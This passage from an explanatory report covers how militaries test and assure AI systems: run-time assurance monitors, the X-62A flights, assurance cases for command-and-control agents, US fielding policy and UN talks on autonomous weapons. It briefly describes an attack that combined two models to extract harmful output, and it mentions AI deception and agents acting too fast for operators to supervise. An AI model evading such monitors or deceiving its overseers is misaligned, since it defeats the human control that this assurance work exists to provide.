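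The department states near the beginning of the manual that its procedures do not apply to generative AI, which includes the language models behind today's AI agents. They also do not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it closer to a goal. The department intends to add both when test procedures for them mature. Developers use reinforcement learning to train systems that steer vehicles and defend against attack, and generative AI to build agents that plan. So in December 2024 the department had operational test procedures for systems like the classifier that tells tanks from trucks, but not for the systems that most worry Roff and Danks.

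The 2025 guidebook covers the earlier, developmental tests. It urges testers to join a project while developers are still choosing their data and goals, because a badly chosen goal can ruin a system even if the system learns it perfectly. In one hypothetical example, a contract rewards a chemical-weapon detector only for catching attacks. Training then pushes the detector towards false alarms, possibly until troops can't use it. The guidebook leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. The department expected to revise both the manual and the guidebook, so their provisions may have changed since publication.

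### What the added methods can show

Simulation makes it practical to run the 2,995 trials that, if all succeed, support a claim of 99.9 percent reliability. It also allows much larger tests. If a weapon completed a million simulated engagements without a failure, testers could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate was no more than about three in a million. However, this figure would apply only to the simulated weapon in the simulated world.

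Simulation is often more useful for finding failures than for counting successes. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends automated searches that use each result to choose the next test, moving towards situations the model handles badly. Such a search needs an accredited simulation, but even a failure that may not be real is useful, because testers can try to reproduce it with the real weapon. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence. Testers also cannot simulate everything that matters. Helmer says nobody can yet simulate the human part of a human-machine team in a validated way.

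Designed experiments get more information from a limited number of live trials. Testers vary range, weather and target type together, fit a curve to the results, and use it to estimate performance in conditions they didn't test. The department warns that this tends to overestimate the predictability of learned systems, because it assumes performance changes smoothly between tested points. A classifier that fails only on vehicles lying on their sides could do very well in such an experiment. The department therefore wants testers to measure worst-case performance separately from average performance, by deliberately trying to make the system fail.

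Engineers can use formal proof to show that no input within stated bounds will make a system violate a mathematically defined property, which no number of trials can show. For some trained models, they can also calculate an upper limit on the error. A proof applies to a mathematical description of the system, so it holds for a real aircraft only if the aircraft behaves as described. Proofs also get harder as systems grow, so engineers mostly use them for small components with precise requirements.

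An armed force can also field a weapon in stages, first in exercises, then on low-risk missions, then in combat. Twenty aircraft that each fly fifty missions without a serious failure provide a thousand trials. If those trials are independent and the software stays the same, they support a claim of 99.7 percent reliability, which is higher than most test programmes can demonstrate. But the record covers only the conditions the aircraft encountered, and an enemy may hold back its best jammer for a more important battle.

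Monitoring in service can then detect problems that the tests missed. Michael Boardman, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, told the Seoul session that a system must be tested again whenever its setting or use changes, and that this testing may have to be done rapidly and in the theatre of war. Retesting takes trained people, and the Pentagon has cut the staff of its operational test office. Monitoring also detects a problem only after it has begun, and the first sign of a problem with a weapon may be a strike on the wrong target.

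### Run-time assurance

Another method, run-time assurance, does not require engineers to prove that a learned controller is always safe. They pair it with a simpler system that can overrule it, and concentrate their checking on the simpler one. In an aircraft, it works roughly like this:

1. The learned controller reads the instruments and proposes a command, such as a steep dive.
2. A monitor checks whether the command would take the aircraft past a set limit. It may also check whether the situation resembles anything in the training data, or whether a tiny change in the inputs would produce a very different command.
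3. If the command passes these checks, the aircraft carries it out.
4. If it fails, a simpler backup controller takes over, or the monitor alters the command just enough to respect the limit.
5. Once the danger has passed, the learned controller resumes.

The monitor has to step in early enough to matter. One way to arrange this is a control barrier function, which ties the permitted speed of approach to the distance that remains. Let h be the aircraft's height above a safety floor. The simplest form of the rule is:

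dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the height changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. If α is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 100 feet per second. The limit falls to 50 feet per second at 500 feet above the floor, and to zero at the floor. An aircraft that obeys the rule and starts at height h₀ above the floor will still be at least h₀e⁻ᵅᵗ above it after t seconds, a height that never reaches zero. Real designs must also allow for the time an aircraft takes to respond to its controls.

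*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) extends the idea to avoiding other aircraft and staying inside a permitted area. The researchers tested their design on a computer model of a modified F-16. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew the simulated jet towards another aircraft, and the safety system had to steer it away. The method's main attraction is that its guarantee does not depend on how the network produces its commands.

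Run-time assurance, however, creates new work for testers. Under the Department of Defense guidebook, they must verify that the monitor detects problems in real time, that the switch between controllers is fast and reliable, and that the backup can perform the mission. They must also look for harmful interactions between the parts and, if the backup is a person, consider fatigue, attention and reaction time. The department warns that the causes of poor performance may be harder to diagnose than in a system with one controller.

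### The X-62A

The best-known example of learned control inside hard limits is the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has used for more than two decades to test flight controls. In 2022 it received computers that could run machine-learning models. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that a DARPA programme made 21 test flights with it between December 2022 and September 2023. Colonel James Valpiana, the school's commandant, called the December 2022 flights the first in which machine-learning agents controlled a fighter's flight path.

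In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose encounters. Edwards Air Force Base says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

The AI's control was always restricted. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes its conditions as tightly constrained. A safety system first proven in the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits, and the 2022 upgrade did not change it. Defence Connect reports that a safety pilot stays on board to take control in an emergency.

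These protections let the engineers work quickly, because the safety of the flight did not rest on the agent alone. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that they reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code in all. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers could switch the aircraft between the algorithms of two research programmes in minutes, and pilots sometimes completed tests for both within hours.

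The base says the flights proved that aviation can safely use non-deterministic AI (AI that may respond differently to the same input). The flights show that a team can fly an experimental agent close to another aircraft if other systems and a pilot stand ready to intervene. They are much weaker evidence of how reliable any agent was. Even 21 flawless flights by one unchanged agent would support a claim of only 87 percent reliability at the usual 95 percent confidence, and these agents changed almost every day.

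*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a later campaign that tested the limits themselves. Between 9 and 20 September 2024, the X-62A flew with Guardrails, a safety system that uses control barrier functions. A human pilot flew the aircraft in place of an AI agent and deliberately tried to break the limits at some of the test points. Guardrails passed all 14. If those were independent trials of the same thing, 14 successes would support a claim of about 81 percent reliability, so most of the confidence in such a system has to come from its mathematics. A pilot trying to break the limits is a severe test, but an AI agent might still put the aircraft into a position that no pilot would think to try.

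These flights lacked much of what an agent would face in combat. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air ones. Flying well in these tests therefore does not show that an agent can find an enemy who is hiding or jamming its radar. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a safety study for a planned flight test of a learned wingman, limits the test to daylight flights without an adversary, and engineers would plan every scenario and try it in simulation first. These precautions are sensible in a flight test, but they make its results a poor predictor of performance in combat.

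### Limits on judgement

A limit on altitude is easy to write because the aircraft can measure its height and everyone can agree on the minimum, but a limit on bad judgement is much harder. A monitor enforcing a rule against attacking civilians would have to recognise them. If a simple program could do that reliably, the weapon would hardly need a learned one. If the monitor is another learned classifier, testers again have the problem of testing a learned system.

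Finding a safe backup action can also be difficult. An aircraft that gets too low can level its wings and climb. A weapon that can't tell whether a truck carries soldiers can hold fire, but this may endanger the troops the weapon is defending, even as it protects the people in the truck. For a bad campaign plan, there may be no safe backup, because waiting is sometimes the worst choice.

Engineers can still restrict the consequences of bad judgement with the kind of outer limits McFarland wants. They can also give the weapon the coordinates of every known hospital, or require a person to approve each strike. None of these protections improves the weapon's choice between two trucks inside the permitted area.

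### The assurance case

Proofs, trials, simulations and service records provide different kinds of evidence, and someone has to judge what the evidence shows as a whole. Testers increasingly do this with an assurance case, which consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two.

For the safety system on the X-62A, the claim might be that the aircraft will never fly below a certain height. The evidence would include the mathematical proof and the test flights. The argument would be the developers' reasons for believing that the proof's equations describe this aircraft well enough and that its next flight will resemble the earlier ones. The makers of the Mark 14 torpedo had a clear claim and plenty of evidence from the Newport range, but the torpedo failed because they never examined the argument that those results would hold in the Pacific.

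In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, propose assurance cases for all the department's AI. The top-level claim of these cases is that a system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. They accept that no system is free of risk, and they think any declaration of assurance must depend on continued oversight, with new validation at intervals or after particular events, because AI may learn or its surroundings may change.

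That framework sensibly extends existing testing, but it leaves each programme with the hard tasks of defining the scope and finding evidence that covers it.

### AI agents in command and control

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether anyone could make such a case for AI agents that help commanders direct their forces. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched Agent Network, whose AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so an agent that only gives advice may fall outside it.

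Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They extracted 240 test practices from the documents, counting a practice only if the source described what it examined, at what stage, and by what criterion. For each practice, they identified what it assumed about the system under test, then asked whether an agent's typical features, such as lasting memory or the ability to delegate tasks, undermine that assumption. They found eight assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

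| What established tests assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent devises new actions, and similar tasks may lead it down very different paths |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | New tools, databases and agents can join after certification |
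| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can link one run to another |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Accumulated memory alters behaviour under the same software version |
| The objective stays the same | The agent changes its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange free-form messages, and sound parts can add up to an unsound plan |
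| A human operator can supervise the system | The agent may act too fast, too often or too obscurely for the operator to follow |

One of their scenarios shows the trouble with sorting behaviour into classes. An agent that allocates forces proposes to transfer a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes to move the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Testers using an ordinary method would class both as unit reassignments and try one of them. If they tried the harmless transfer, they would learn nothing about the other move, which could lose the battle.

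In another scenario, one agent plans supplies, another plans strikes, and a third plans reconnaissance. Each plan is good on its own, but the three assume different timings and positions for the same forces. Staff officers might have caught the conflict when they compared their plans. When an agent combines the plans instead, the conflict may appear only in the combined plan.

Richard and colleagues locate the failure in the argument part of the assurance case. Testers can follow every procedure, collect accurate results, and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. Richard and colleagues find no support in the public record for broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave. Kapusta and colleagues' top-level claim would be hard to defend for such a system unless its makers defined its scope very narrowly.

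They are more hopeful about narrower claims. They set out ten, covering whether testers can specify an agent's behaviour, whether it stays stable, and what happens when agents work together. Four kinds of claim look recoverable if the methods mature:

- The agent is fit for a stated role under stated conditions. Makers of self-driving cars already define the roads, weather and speeds that a car can handle, though a battlefield resists such a list far more than a road does.
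- Testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan from the steps that led to it, even when the final answer looks acceptable. Language models can help to grade these steps, but in the first expert-checked comparison of such graders, none did well on every type of task.
- Software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect. This applies run-time assurance to agents, and it works only for rules that somebody can state precisely.
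- Testers know how much the agent's behaviour varies when it repeats the same task from the same starting point, and can show that the variation stays within declared bounds.

Evidence about groups of agents is weaker. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker tried to get harmful output from two AI models. Each model alone complied less than 3 percent of the time, but the attacker succeeded 43 percent of the time by combining them. The experiment did not involve a command system, and it shows only that tests of separate models can miss a danger that arises when the models are combined. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to attack the assembled system and to reopen its assurance case when an agent joins or the structure changes.

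Some uncertainty will remain after this work. Richard and colleagues want the people who approve a system to name an owner for each unresolved risk and to set conditions under which test evidence expires. Officials would then keep revisiting the decision to field an agent for as long as they use it. Neither Richard and colleagues nor Directive 3000.09 specifies how large a change in behaviour should trigger new tests or withdrawal.

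The study has important limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Classified programmes may have solved problems that look unsolved in public documents, which also omit much of what skilled testers do. The interviewees came from the authors' personal contacts. Most importantly, the authors ran no tests and reasoned only from the features of agents and written descriptions of test methods. Many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints, and nobody has tried them in command and control. They examined the supervision of agents only in part, so their ten claims do not establish that an operator could step in effectively.

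A tester who believes in extending existing methods could fairly object that the study does not specify how much agents weaken each assumption. It treats a small weakening that extra trials could repair the same as a complete failure. An armed force could also restore several of the assumptions by fixing the list of tools, forbidding new agents after certification, and wiping the memory after every mission. Richard and colleagues recognise this option and its drawback. In their example of a naval task group, an agent keeps a picture of the surrounding sea from one watch to the next. If its makers freeze its memory, testers will understand it better, but the relieving officer will lose what it gathered during the previous watch, which was the reason for having the agent.

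## Two opposed policies: field early, or exclude what cannot be predicted

Armed forces have to decide whether to field a system before all its risks are resolved. Since January 2026, US policy has been to field AI quickly and improve it in use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch want binding rules that would ban some autonomous weapons from war. The ICRC would include weapons whose effects a commander cannot anticipate.

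### The American policy in 2026

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy, "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", in a memorandum of 9 January. Kane and Chaudhry, writing in War on the Rocks in August, report that it requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which is to meet monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI.

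The board's targets include testing rules. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says the department now treats barriers in test and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Directive 3000.09, which sets the rules for senior review and retesting, is department policy rather than an act of Congress, so it seems to fall within the board's power.

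President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June. As Kane and Chaudhry describe it, the memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and sets a one-month limit for deploying new models. One of its four pillars is assurance, the principle that military AI should be reliable, controllable and lawful, and it orders standard testing methods and a reserve corps of outside experts. But it doesn't put an office in charge of assurance or fund the work.

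The directive may change. The Cipher Brief reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee on 19 May that the directive "absolutely needs updating". Senator Joni Ernst had asked whether the department had formally reviewed its rules, given that it wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year. Michael cited new threats and lessons from the war with Iran, and he expected the rules on autonomy to change more often. He mentioned no draft or date in his reported answer. The 2023 directive can remain in force for up to ten years.

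On 30 September Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to bring the services' scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November that sets the timetable. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs legislation, but according to the memorandum, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. In early December 2026 the command had no permanent commander, but it had an approved mission to build cheap unmanned systems rapidly and adapt them. None of the milestones that Vincent lists concerns testing.

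### The case for speed

A weapon can't protect anyone while it is still being tested. Michael gave the senators the examples of systems that would find mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor that might destroy a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys. Until the mine-hunting systems are approved, sailors have to find the mines some other way.

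Suppose, using invented figures, that this system would save two sailors a month, and that another six months of tests would have a one in ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 50 people. Waiting would then lose twelve lives and save five on average, so the navy should field the system now. If the fault would kill 200 people, the tests would save 20 on average, and the navy should wait. Advocates of speed are right that cautious officials tend to notice only the deaths a faulty weapon causes and not those that delay causes. But a programme that has skipped its early tests has little basis for estimating the chance of finding such a fault. The people at risk could also be foreign civilians rather than the sailors who benefit.

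A second argument for fielding early is that test ranges cannot reproduce war, as the US Navy learned from the Mark 14 torpedo. No range can include a jammer that the enemy has kept secret. Delaying an AI system to test it also defeats the purpose of testing, because the system goes out of date in the meantime. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take twelve to eighteen months, according to Kane and Chaudhry, while the leading models change every few months. If a new version appears every three months, four to six will have followed the first by the time it is certified.

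Combat also produces far more data than testing. In Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The 412th Test Wing flies about 1,900 test missions in a year. If one unchanged AI system had played a part in every strike, and all 13,000 had independently gone as intended, the record would support a claim of about 99.98 percent reliability, based on more trials than any peacetime test programme could afford.

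In a January speech at SpaceX, Hegseth called military AI a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI's behaviour matches what people intend.

### Who keeps the record

The 13,000 strikes would be useful evidence only if somebody had established what each one hit and traced the errors to their causes. Submariners fired hundreds of Mark 14 torpedoes in combat before anyone determined how deep they ran, and an analyst looking at a burnt-out truck from the air may never learn who was inside. Frequent updates make the record harder to use, because a force that adopts each new model within a month has to keep starting its record again.

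Kane and Chaudhry doubt that the Pentagon can do this work. During Epic Fury, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude inside a targeting platform, Maven Smart System. The software generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The latest public figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024, when it identified 60 percent of objects correctly and human analysts identified 84 percent. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the gap may have closed, but nobody outside the programme can tell, and the department relies on its vendors' benchmarks. Intelligence officials want to use Maven for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would leave one officer 3.6 seconds for each.

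In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office best placed to check such systems, roughly in half and gave it seven days to make the change. The office has since removed nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Kane and Chaudhry don't oppose speed and think many of the old barriers deserved to go, but they argue that weak testing will slow adoption, because soldiers bypass systems they don't trust. They also report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

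In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets, and others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results:

- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
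- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

The first result isn't necessarily bad, since a careful team should find risks. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that some projects were at an early stage and that the guidelines come from a memo rather than binding instructions. The sample is also small. Even if the auditors had picked the ten projects at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The third result still matters directly to the case for early fielding, because using a system produces experience but little evidence if nobody monitors it.

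The auditors recommended that the Pentagon clarify the duties and meeting schedule of the office that oversees responsible AI and deal with its lack of staff. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. The division that helps teach the guidelines was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, and the auditors reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Hegseth's broader reply is that staff and committee cycles of "months and years" are unacceptable. That is a fair complaint about paperwork, but it doesn't answer the complaint that there are too few testers. Having fewer testers makes each test take longer, which makes it more tempting to waive the test.

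Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that if real combat is the only convincing test of an AI weapon, a government unsure what its weapons can do has a reason to look for a conflict in which to try them. They cite no case of this happening.

### Who decides that a model is reliable enough

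A model's developer, as well as the armed forces, might judge whether the model is fit for a weapon. The developer's role was part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Anthropic insisted on keeping the ability to limit the use of its models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, and by 1 May it had authorised eight companies, up from one, to supply advanced AI to its most secret networks.

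Michael gave the department's side at the May hearing. According to The Cipher Brief, he said Anthropic's terms of service ruled out uses that the Pentagon wanted to develop, such as managing battles and directing interceptions. The company had also questioned whether the military had misused its software in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The department concluded from this that Anthropic was "not a reliable partner". Michael said Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to terms covering all lawful uses.

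Reliability here can refer to the supplier or to the model. Michael argued that a force cannot depend on a supplier that may object in the middle of an operation. Limits on fully autonomous warfare concern whether anyone should depend on the model to choose targets by itself, and a model can fail at that even if its supplier cooperates. Kane and Chaudhry see problems in leaving such decisions to a private company, but they think the state of the Pentagon's own testing weakens its claim to be the sole judge. The June memorandum nevertheless orders the department to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their technology, so a developer who doubts that a model is ready can still say so but can no longer limit its use by contract.

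The phrase "all lawful uses" would settle the matter if the law stated how reliable a weapon must be.

### The law that exclusion rests on

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in war, places three main duties on anyone who plans an attack, and each requires the attacker to look ahead. Distinction means aiming only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage he anticipates. Precaution means taking all feasible steps to check the target and reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

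Suppose an officer sends an autonomous weapon into a town for two hours to destroy supply trucks. One truck is in a walled depot, where a strike would harm nobody else. Another is parked outside a school, where a strike might kill twenty children. The officer has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage before launching the weapon, but doesn't know which truck it will choose, and can't cancel a strike near the school without learning of it in time. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes this situation, in which users "likely will not know who or what will be struck".

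The officer can recover much of the missing knowledge by limiting the weapon to the depot and to ten minutes. The legal objection therefore depends on the circumstances in which the weapon is used, and the same weapon might be lawful against warships on the open sea but unlawful in the town.

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions separately requires its members to review each new weapon before it reaches the officer and decide whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, explains that the reviewer considers the circumstances in which the force intends to use the weapon. If those change, the force needs new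 advice. After the review, commanders may assume that the weapons their state issues to them are lawful, within any limits the review sets.

That arrangement puts a heavy burden on the reviewer, who depends on the testers. Boothby asks whether good test results are enough when nobody can explain how the system produced them, since it may have been right for the wrong reasons and could later apply the same logic with disastrous results. He also says that testers would need a complete list of what can make an AI perform badly, including bias, hacking and deception by the AI itself, and would have to test for all of it. Nobody has such a list for an agent that devises its own plans. If the weapon also learns after its review, the commander may be relying on a legal judgement about a system that has since changed.

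### What the proposals would ban

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively cruel effects. The ICRC also wants two stricter rules that don't depend on judging how predictable a weapon's effects are.

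The first would forbid autonomous weapons that target people. Soldiers become protected as soon as they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. The second would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank rarely becomes a civilian object, but a civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops and stops being one when it returns to civilian use, so a weapon that attacks buses can easily hit one after its status has changed.

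Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, calls for a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In its commentary on the American Directive 3000.09, Human Rights Watch says the ban should cover weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, as well as those that target people. It objects that the directive contains no absolute prohibition and that officials can waive its senior reviews. It also notes that the 2012 version required procedures to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures, while the 2023 version calls for testers to have "sufficient confidence" that they are.

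The newer wording describes what tests can do more accurately, because no finite number of trials can ensure anything. The main disagreement is about what to do when confidence falls short. The directive explains that minimising the risk of failure does not mean "never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch replies that some weapons should never engage targets.

The two policies conflict less over Michael's own examples than their advocates suggest. The ICRC lists missiles among the objects that are military by nature, and sea mines presumably qualify too. A mine-hunter or missile interceptor could therefore meet the ICRC's two stricter rules, although its makers would still have to show they could anticipate its effects. The policies conflict more over a weapon that targets infantry, or one that decides whether a pickup truck belongs to a militia.

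Opponents of a ban also argue that a commander who may not use an autonomous weapon might shell the town instead and kill more civilians. Russia told a UN meeting in September that these weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm, and that existing law is enough, according to an automatic transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The claim that they reduce harm may prove true for some weapons, but checking it requires the kind of comparative test that Cummings proposed and that nobody yet knows how to run for moving targets. Opponents also object that rivals might cheat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that some attack drones can already switch between asking a person for approval and acting by themselves, so an inspector could learn little by looking at the aircraft.

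Simmons-Edler and colleagues also object that common definitions are too broad. Critics say the American definition of lethal autonomous weapons could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s that homes in on radars, attacks without further orders, but it follows a simple tracking rule and behaves predictably. The researchers would therefore require extra oversight only for systems that need machine learning to work, and so carry its particular risks, and whose learned part helps decide or advise on the use of force. These criteria identify learned judgement much better than the word "autonomous" does. But systems that meet them would face closer scrutiny, not a ban, so regulators would still have to decide which systems to allow.

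### How predictable a weapon must be

The most important objection to exclusion is that no weapon is fully predictable. An artillery crew doesn't know exactly where its next shell will land, and armies have used artillery lawfully for as long as these rules have existed.

The crew does know how far its shells scatter, however. Suppose that half of a gun's shells land within 100 metres of the aiming point, and that they scatter equally in all directions in the usual bell-shaped pattern. The share that lands within r metres is then

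P(r) = 1 − 0.5^((r/100)²)

| Distance from the aiming point | Share of shells that land within it |
|---|---|
| 100 metres | 50% |
| 200 metres | 94% |
| 300 metres | 99.8% |

If a hospital is 300 metres from the target, an artillery officer can expect about one shell in 500 to land at least that far off, in any direction, and can use that figure to decide whether to fire. For a learned system that chooses targets, testers can measure an error rate on the scenes they tried, but they often can't say how the rate changes in a new town. Without a figure for that risk, an officer can't weigh it in the proportionality judgement. So the use of inaccurate artillery doesn't show that any amount of unpredictability is acceptable.

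The objection still exposes a gap in the proposals, which do not specify how much predictability is enough. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) asks what level of predictability and understandability is appropriate for an AI weapon in a given use, and how anyone could assure that a weapon reaches it. The draft ban forbids use where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects "as required by" humanitarian law, but that law sets no numerical threshold. In a United Nations transcript of talks on the draft, one delegation argues that the law requires a forward-looking judgment based on a weapon's normal or expected use, not "perfect prediction". That reading is reasonable, but it leaves open how good the prediction has to be.

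Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. Their national policies would set thresholds for different uses, and testers would measure each system against the threshold for its use. He suggests that, on a scale of zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten and most uses of force a high score. He doesn't say how to measure the score, and the success-testing arithmetic still applies to rare errors. If the 412th Test Wing spent all its missions for 30 days on one new model, it would fly about 156 missions. If none failed, they would support a claim of a 98 percent success rate, which might be enough for choosing a patrol route but would be poor for telling soldiers from civilians.

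Boothby accepts the argument that people are fallible too, but thinks their errors are easier to identify and learn from, while an AI's error may be impossible to explain in time to prevent the next one. The Black Hawk shootdown fits his view, since investigators could trace the human mistakes behind it. But once software engineers find a fault, they can correct it in every copy of the program.

### Learning in service and the UN talks

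The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), says states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its "mission parameters" without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". It also says states should review a weapon again for compliance with the law if its makers modify it in a way that significantly affects how it identifies, selects or engages targets.

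These clauses would stop a weapon from extending its own search area or adding trucks to a list that contained only tanks. Like Directive 3000.09, they deal less clearly with a weapon whose orders stay the same while the way it identifies targets changes. For example, a weapon ordered to attack tanks might gradually learn to classify tractors as tanks. A lawyer could argue that this is a modification that affects target identification and therefore requires a new review. But no engineer would have decided to make the change, so it might not occur to anyone to request a review. The draft also leaves "significantly" undefined. A simpler rule would forbid any change to a weapon's targeting software between reviews, but that would also stop the software from learning about a new enemy.

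States kept arguing over predictability in 2026. Early in the year, some participants complained that the draft left out earlier wording on predictability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. By July the text required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC urged states to keep that requirement and the duty to test weapons in realistic and varied conditions. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The group's chair told the United Nations meeting that the measures rest on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

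The report then went to the convention's review conference in Geneva, held every five years. In August the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC had called it "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the conference launch negotiations. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

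On 21 November, the conference agreed to more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states are to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but have not decided whether it will be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Some observers want to move the negotiations to a forum where one country can't block them. Until there is an accord, each state will continue to decide for itself, under existing law, which autonomous weapons are predictable enough to use.

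Even a binding accord might not cover AI of the kind used in Epic Fury. The December 2025 draft applies to weapons that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. In Epic Fury, Claude helped generate and rank targets but did not attack them. An attack on a wrongly chosen target from a list of 1,000 can kill the same people whether a machine or an officer gives the final order. Boothby asks whether a human decision that relies on an AI's unexplained output is tainted in the same way as an autonomous weapon's decision, and he leaves much of the answer to the states that acquire such systems.

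## Does a test result still hold after the system has learned?

An armed force that fields an AI system always relies on earlier test results. How long those results stay valid depends on when the system learns. Some systems learn only before delivery. Developers retrain others and release them as new versions. AI agents can also change as their memory grows, even if their software stays the same.

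### Trained once and then frozen

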